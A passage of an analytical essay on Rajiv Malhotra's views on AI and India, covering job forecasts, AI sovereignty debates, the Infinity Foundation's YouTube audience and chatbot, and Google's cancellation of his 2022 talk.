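Malhotra expects AI to destroy the jobs of poorly educated Indians and to create jobs for a small, well-schooled minority in places like Bengaluru. He complains that most forecasters for India start from Western studies, ask executives leading questions, and treat the poorest 500 million people as an afterthought. This is a fair criticism, but his own forecast also lacks research that starts from Indian conditions and includes the poor.

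The available figures cover software workers, who are among the best educated people in India, and not the group Malhotra expected to suffer. Lan reports that the country's software industry association counted a net loss of 1,427 jobs in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the sharpest fall in more than a year. The industry employs over five million people, so it lost fewer than three jobs in every 10,000. If AI disrupts these workers' jobs first, Malhotra will have correctly predicted the disruption but misidentified who would suffer from it.

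### Foreign groups using AI: untestable as he states it

In the book, Malhotra writes that the foreign networks behind the Breaking India forces are "well-funded and AI savvy" and use Indian data to build and test psychological models for manipulating people. In the Manushi video, he tells the academic Madhu Kishwar that the financier George Soros has a role in "manipulating Indian psychology" and that missionaries use AI. He also says he had to go underground to gather his research. In *AI & Its Social Impact*, he adds that people have used AI-driven social media to start riots in India, Hong Kong and the Middle East.

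None of this identifies a particular system, data set or riot that an outsider could investigate. Secrecy might explain the lack of detail, but the claims still need evidence.

Independent evidence supports a much smaller claim, that foreigners have used AI to interfere in Indian politics at least once. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Israeli company, STOIC, from using its models to write comments about India's election. The comments attacked the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI said it disrupted the activity within a day of its start. But STOIC was a commercial firm writing political comments, so the case doesn't show that missionaries or foundations are building psychological models of Indian communities.

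### China, India and foreign rule

Balakrishnan reports that, according to Malhotra's book, China's GDP was $191 billion and India's $186 billion in the 1980s, and China's is now five times larger. This comparison seems to support the book's larger story. World Bank data in current dollars agree with him if "the 1980s" means 1980.

| | China | India | China's figure divided by India's |
|---|---|---|---|
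| GDP, 1980 | $191 billion | $186 billion | 1.03 |
| GDP, 2019 | about $14.3 trillion | about $2.8 trillion | 5.0 |
| GDP per person, 1980 | about $195 | about $267 | 0.7 |

By 2021 China's GDP was between five and six times India's. From 1980 to 2019 China's GDP grew by about 11.7 percent a year in dollar terms and India's by about 7.2 percent. Over those 39 years, the difference turned near equality into a fivefold gap.

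Malhotra attributes China's lead over India to its escape from prolonged foreign rule, which he says let it develop according to its own ideas of society and politics. The economic record doesn't support this explanation. British rule in India ended in 1947, yet in 1980 the two economies were the same size and the average Indian was richer than the average Chinese. The gap opened after China began its market reforms in 1978, while India didn't begin reforms on a similar scale until 1991. Taiwan and South Korea also grew very quickly after decades as Japanese colonies.

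Colonial habits of mind may have delayed India's reforms, as Malhotra could reply, but the GDP figures cannot show whether they did. He also weakens this explanation when he writes that China "adopted the American model" of linking the army, industry and universities. If so, China gained at least as much from copying a foreign system well as from following its own ideas.

### What he wants India to do

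Malhotra also bases his advice on that American model. As a student in the 1970s, he got security clearance to attend Pentagon meetings with his professor, and he saw how defence money gave students serious problems to work on. He credits this system with the internet and the beginnings of the driverless car. In India, he says, the armed forces, companies and universities work separately and on a small scale. He wants the defence ministry to draw up a national AI plan and fund research through large grants and contracts.

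His smaller proposals for India include spending more on AI, steering students towards science and engineering, and giving emigrants reasons to return. He says that where the state has valuable data, as at the Kumbh Mela, it should invite bids from five to ten Indian universities and award three or four contracts. He also promised a sequel explaining how India could leap ahead by 10 to 20 years.

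These ideas are sensible apart from the leap, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that most countries will find it "virtually impossible to catch up". The IndiaAI Mission follows part of the advice by paying for Indian teams' computing, though it does so through the civilian technology ministry. Chariot's two founders are Stanford graduates who set up their company in Noida, near Delhi, which is the kind of return to India he hoped for.

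The new Indian models have not made him more optimistic. His interview with the podcast Bharatvaarta, dated 21 May 2025 in its episode list, was called *India Is Losing the AI War*. He blamed this on India's failure to build its own AI platforms, along with caste politics and "woke education", and called for a Ministry of Civilization.

Two months after the Delhi summit, Malhotra returned to the subject on his podcast in *India's Sovereignty in a Changing World Order* (2026), though the episode's description does not mention the summit. He argued that India has a "fundamental lack" of its own research and intellectual property and faces digital colonization by the United States and China. The speakers compared Indian engineers in foreign companies' local offices to sepoys, the Indian soldiers who served in the East India Company's army. The complaint about ownership is still reasonable, but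 "fundamental lack" is too strong for a country that had just launched a 105-billion-parameter model.

### The same fear from other people

In November 2026 Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India might become a digital colony. He thinks Indians shouldn't be proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, as many are. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth.

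This is very close to Malhotra's argument, but nothing suggests that Raghavan got it from him. Both men could have drawn on Indian nationalists' complaints about the cotton trade in the nineteenth century. Raghavan also has a commercial interest, because Sarvam sells the alternative. In September his co-founder Pratyush Kumar had been much more optimistic, saying that India already had its own models, access to chips and a growing pool of talent, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026).

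Others are concerned for different reasons. Hardeep Puri, a minister in the BJP government, argued in *From Panini to the AI stack* (2026) that the world cannot let "only a few capitals" decide how AI systems are built. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, quotes a researcher, Ramakrishnan, who wants Indian models to reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities". This is close to Malhotra's complaint about Western universalism. The American non-profit Mozilla, which does not share the BJP's politics, reported in *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) that almost everyone at the summit opposed letting a few dominant companies control AI, though they could not agree on what "sovereignty" meant.

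The United States used that ambiguity. Its officials offered partners American chips, cloud services and models as a way to build "sovereign" AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). A country that accepts may get excellent technology, but the supplier could still withdraw some of it. The US also endorsed the summit's nonbinding Delhi Declaration, which supports voluntary cooperation.

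### Does India need to build the largest models?

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa thinks India is chasing "yesterday's opportunity". In *India Must Build on Existing AI Systems* (2025), he pointed out that dozens of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, already exist. Several are free to download, including DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Llama from the United States and Mistral from France. He would rather India built on these, and by 2026 he was arguing that future growth depends on smaller, specialised models.

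Vinod Dham, the engineer known for his work on Intel's Pentium chip, replied in July 2026 in the Hindustan Times article *Become creators, not just consumers of tech*. He agreed that India need not outspend the United States or China on the world's largest model, but argued that a country has to master foundation models before it can make the next breakthrough. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers can become good enough by adapting other people's models or have to train their own.

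This disagreement crosses party lines. Organiser's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from a weekly linked to the RSS, favours "small AI" that avoids huge spending on chips and data centres. Suresh Prabhu, a former BJP minister, and his co-author Shobhit Mathur want India to take part in the race but see "no enduring national advantage in being second at the same game". They propose that India study how the brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts of power.

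Rajeev Srinivasan offers a more practical test of sovereignty in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), a Rediff column from November. He defines it as "the ability to keep working when something outside your control changes", such as a price, a licence or an embargo. He argues that India should own enough of each layer of the technology that no decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley could shut down an Indian hospital or court. By 2030 he wants at least two credible Indian models and tested backup systems for critical services.

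That is a better goal than Malhotra's leap of 10 to 20 years, because India could reach it even if it stays behind. It also gives a clearer way to judge Sarvam's decision to offer customers other companies' models, including several from China, through a service that runs on chips in India. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* describes the argument over whether a company that receives government support for computing should build a business on foreign models. By Srinivasan's test, a Chinese model that Sarvam has already downloaded is fairly safe, although India would still depend on foreigners for the next version.

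## The YouTube channel, the foundation's AI projects and their audience, 2021 to 2026

Malhotra presented his case about AI to a wider public mainly through videos. The Infinity Foundation runs a YouTube channel, Infinity Foundation Official, and in early 2021 put much of its effort into promoting the AI book. In its February newsletter, the Infinity Foundation (2021) listed nine interviews and panels on the book or on Indian innovation, three of them in Hindi, and 20 short animated films about AI.

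### The films and discussions of 2021

The series has 20 two-minute films, about 40 minutes in total. Eight of the titles concern India, China or colonial power, among them "Return of East India Company", "Digital Colonization" and "Indian Robber Barons". Others include "Useless Masses", "Superhumans" and "Depopulation".

The book discusses opponents, such as the economists who cite the Luddites. Films this short have little room for objections, because a two-minute narration runs to roughly 300 words, which is enough for a claim and an image.

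The longer discussions include more of the book's argument. Malhotra and Vijay Raghavan, then the Indian government's chief scientific adviser, discussed privacy laws that rely on anonymising data or keeping servers in the country. They also covered how companies can use anonymous data to model particular communities, which is one of the book's stronger points. Some guests were more hopeful than Malhotra. The investor Venkatesh Shukla agreed that India lagged in semiconductors and medical equipment, but pointed to its record in space research, atomic energy and Aadhaar, the national digital identity system. He thought the government's Startup India programme was starting a virtuous cycle.

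The foundation also told supporters that the book had "gained tremendous traction among the academic community". Its evidence was ten answers on Quora, a website where anyone can answer questions. Subhodeep Mukhopadhyay, who later became chief executive of the foundation's Indian arm, wrote six of them. Those six answers show a supporter promoting the book and are not evidence of academic interest.

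### The interview with Madhu Kishwar

Malhotra made his most serious accusations, about George Soros and missionaries, in his video with Madhu Kishwar, the academic behind the magazine Manushi. According to Manushi's published summary, he disclosed some things "publicly for the first time". The summary also lists the rise of "Breaking India Forces 2.0".

The summary mentions no AI system, payment, document or incident that would support the accusations. In the summary, Kishwar challenges Malhotra only on his view that the social sciences are becoming obsolete and that Indian social scientists have failed to keep up. She was also a friendly interviewer. In 2025 he named her among the old friends he wanted a film-maker to interview about his life.

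### Essays, and a call for Sanskrit language models

In 2023 the foundation brought in other writers on AI with *The Power of Future Machines*, an essay collection edited by Manogna Sastry, who leads the foundation's research team. Organiser's *Book review for ethical responsible AI* (2023) lists chapters on national security, bias in content moderation and India's part in a "battle for world dominion", and recommends the book as a corrective to a "skewed AI discourse". Divya Reddy, a trustee of the foundation, co-wrote an essay that extends Malhotra's older argument to AI, which it treats as an "enabler of Western universalism".

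A student group at the University of Delhi hosted one launch. According to the Infinity Foundation, Lieutenant General P. J. S. Pannu spoke there about military uses of AI, and the retired Major General Lav Bikram Chand argued for positive engagement with it. Another speaker, Raj Kumar Sharma, explained how individuals could embrace AI and help India lead. Malhotra's book is much less optimistic about AI than Chand and Sharma were.

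Malhotra's own emphasis had shifted by 2024, after chatbots became popular. In two talks that the Infinity Foundation summarised that year, he warned that Western language models would absorb Hindu ideas and translate them into foreign categories. He wanted India to build its own model, "as the Arabs have done with Falcon", a family of models from Abu Dhabi. He said that India would lose the "battle of narratives" without models based on Sanskrit.

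Falcon is an awkward example because its developers trained the early versions mostly on English web pages, so Abu Dhabi owned the model without giving it an Arab view of the world. Ownership would protect India if a foreign supplier cut off access. But to change a model's default assumptions, developers would have to change its training text, and surviving Sanskrit literature is tiny compared with the trillions of words used to train a large model. It would be more practical for developers of India's new models to train on many Indian languages and include good Sanskrit material.

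### AskRajiv

Malhotra also wanted an AI system because, as he told supporters in Delhi in March 2025, he needed a way for people to question his ideas "after I am gone". By then, according to the Infinity Foundation, a volunteer named Ravindra had spent three years on the project, and a second volunteer, Santi, was working on it full time. Malhotra described the system as "trained on my books". He planned to demonstrate it with three of the 16 books he had published, *Breaking India*, *Being Different* and *Snakes in the Ganga* (his 2022 book about Harvard and Indian politics), but not with his book on AI.

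The foundation launched the chatbot, AskRajiv, during its anniversary celebrations in New Jersey that April. It did not name the underlying model in its record of the event or its advertisement for the launch. Even 16 books contain far too little text to teach a machine fluent English, so the volunteers almost certainly began with a model someone else had trained. They could then have trained it further on the books or had it look up relevant passages before answering. This explanation fits Malhotra's worry that such systems "hallucinate", or make things up, and repeat errors that they "learnt" elsewhere.

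The model was probably foreign, because most capable models available in early 2025 came from the United States, China or France. If so, Malhotra's teaching reaches his followers through the kind of system he says dilutes Hindu thought. This would not refute his argument, since a person can object to depending on foreign technology while using it, but it would support Vivek Wadhwa's point that Indians can make useful things from existing models. The project's exposure would depend on whether the volunteers downloaded a model or rent access to one.

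The advertisement is also hard to reconcile with Malhotra's warnings about agency. It promised "mentorship from Rajiv Malhotra himself" and called the chatbot a source of "authentic wisdom and guidance", although he criticises people for treating Google as a deity that answers their questions. The chatbot's users do, however, know whose opinions they are getting.

It is unclear whether AskRajiv is still running. By July 2026 the Infinity Foundation's website menu listed the shop, podcasts and newsletters but not the chatbot. The foundation was not promoting AskRajiv prominently, and may have moved it elsewhere or never opened it to the public.

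### How much of the output concerns AI

After 2021 AI became a minor subject. Of the first 17 videos summarised in the foundation's September 2023 newsletter, only the launch of the essay collection was mainly about AI. In the 2024 newsletter that included the talks on language models, those talks were two of the first 14 videos. Together, that is three out of 31, or about one in ten. Nearly all the others were about Hinduism, caste, American universities or Hindu communities abroad. Two of the 19 books in the website's menu are about AI, a similar proportion.

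This is only a rough estimate, because Malhotra often brings AI into talks on other subjects. In one lecture he listed data mining by American and Chinese technology companies as the fourth of seven forces that he said were breaking India, alongside foreign universities, the media and the Indian judiciary. In a conversation with Joel Finkelstein, an American researcher who studies online hatred of Hindus, he moved from terrorism and internet law to "moronization". Regular viewers therefore hear the AI argument as one part of a larger story about threats to Hindu civilization.

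The balance did not change much in 2025. That year's new book was *Who Is Raising Your Children?*, which the foundation followed with more explainer videos, according to Infinity Foundation's *IF newsletter June 2025 quarter* (2025). None of the five anniversary volumes or four panels in New Jersey was about AI, but in his speech there Malhotra returned to the theme of "algorithm and being", saying that the more predictable people's behaviour is, the less free will they have. This is doubtful, because someone who always keeps promises is easy to predict but may choose to keep each one.

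### Who watches

An encyclopedia entry on Malhotra listed the channel as having 487,000 subscribers and 41.5 million views in July 2022. By 2026 the channel had 89.6 million views and 584,000 subscribers, a subscriber figure that also appears in a copy of the channel's page. Views more than doubled in about four years, while subscribers rose by about a fifth.

The most likely explanation is Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical clips. Lists of the channel's ordinary videos and Shorts from early 2025 show how differently the two perform.

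| | Ordinary videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 54 | 46 |
| Median views | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Most views for one video | 78,000 | 866,000 |
| Total views | about 800,000 | about 2.3 million |

Two Shorts, with 863,000 and 866,000 views, account for three quarters of the Shorts total. Each had more views than all 54 ordinary videos combined, which represented ten months of work. People often see Shorts while scrolling and never subscribe to the channel. Since March 2025, YouTube has also counted a view as soon as a Short starts to play, which raises later totals relative to earlier ones.

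The channel gained about 12 million views a year over the period. If the ten months of ordinary videos were typical, new full-length videos brought in less than a tenth of those views, and the rest came from Shorts and older videos. The foundation credited its growth in 2024 to the "success of a strategy" but did not describe the strategy.

The foundation also reported that subscribers' share of viewing rose from 19.4 percent in the June quarter of 2021 to 52.1 percent in the September quarter of 2023. The share was lowest soon after the AI book's release. The book may have brought in new viewers, but the foundation did not break the figures down by subject.

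The AI videos are hard to compare with the most popular ones because the lists omit nearly all the titles. The only legible title is for a clip of Malhotra and Finkelstein on the dominance of social media and how it makes money, a central theme of the AI book. The clip had 1,100 views, the fewest of the 46 Shorts. One clip is weak evidence, and the animated films of 2021 add none because the foundation's links to them led to Twitter.

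The median ordinary video's view count was about 2 percent of the channel's subscriber count. The foundation says that its viewers are mostly men, that the share of women has been falling, and that the channel does best among people aged 25 to 44. In 2023 it acknowledged that it had more work to do with viewers under 25, who will spend the most years in the labour market that Malhotra expects AI to disrupt.

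### Officials, scientists and the prime minister

Malhotra has also sought a much smaller audience of people with power or expertise. One panel on the AI book included V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and a general. Rishihood University organised another with a lieutenant general and Gautam Sen, a former economic adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. Malhotra also discussed AI with the head of Infosys in India and with the Indian Army's Training Command. The nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar and the computer scientist Vijay Bhatkar, who led the development of India's first supercomputers, endorsed the book.

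These meetings show that Malhotra has access to influential people, but not that he changed any decision about AI. The successes that he and his supporters claim are in disputes about caste and universities. Malhotra says that the founder of the payments company Paytm withheld a promised gift to Harvard because of *Snakes in the Ganga*. The anniversary record credits Mohinder Gulati, a former World Bank adviser, with helping to end a training programme on caste there after Malhotra raised the alarm.

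In his message for the anniversary, dated 16 April 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised Malhotra's part in "developing an educated understanding of Bharatiya [Indian] heritage and culture globally" and the foundation's work with young thinkers, but did not mention AI. Hari Kiran Vadlamani, a fellow entrepreneur and supporter, complained in a tribute for the same occasion that the government had never properly recognised Malhotra's work, and asked it to award him the Padma Bhushan, one of India's highest civilian honours.

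### The cancelled talk at Google

The best-documented dispute over Malhotra's public speaking since 2021 involved Google, one of the companies he criticises, but was not about AI. In April 2022 Google cancelled a talk on caste by Thenmozhi Soundararajan, an activist against caste discrimination, after members of a Hindu employee group called her rhetoric inflammatory. At least one of her critics suggested inviting Malhotra for balance. According to *Google sets rules for HQ guest speakers after row over Indian historian* (2022), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, the employee group later scheduled him to speak about India's positive influence on the world. The organisers cancelled his talk on 10 November, the day before it was due to take place.

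Some employees had complained to senior managers. A document organised by the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some employees of Google and its parent company, noted that Malhotra had described homosexuality as a medical condition and Islam as a destructive force. Reuters added that he had called activists such as Soundararajan "snakes" and criticised affirmative action for lower castes. Employees also argued in messages that letting him speak after cancelling Soundararajan's talk would be inconsistent.

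The Alphabet Workers Union went further in its press release, *Google Cancels Talk by Hindu Fundamentalist & Announces New Policies* (2022), which accused Malhotra of regularly expressing "caste supremacist and violent views" but gave no quotation or example. The union was campaigning for Google to ban caste discrimination explicitly in its global code of conduct, and presented the cancellation as a victory. The specific statements in the document that Reuters saw are better evidence than this general charge.

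Malhotra told Reuters that he supports marginalized communities but opposes "politicizing of bias" in ways that leave societies open to "foreign colonization". In a post that Samuel (2022) quoted in the newspaper Eastern Eye, he called the cancellation "revenge" for Soundararajan's and said he wished Google had brought both sides together to debate. The employees' messages partly support him, since they show that her cancellation counted against his talk, but the complaints also concerned his own statements.

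A week after the cancellation, Google began requiring employees to propose guest speakers at least 12 weeks ahead, get approval from a review team before contacting them, and consider whether the event served a business purpose. It also told employees to avoid topics that could be "disruptive or undermine Google's culture of belonging". These rules allowed Google to turn away both Malhotra and Soundararajan, which made the debate he wanted less likely.
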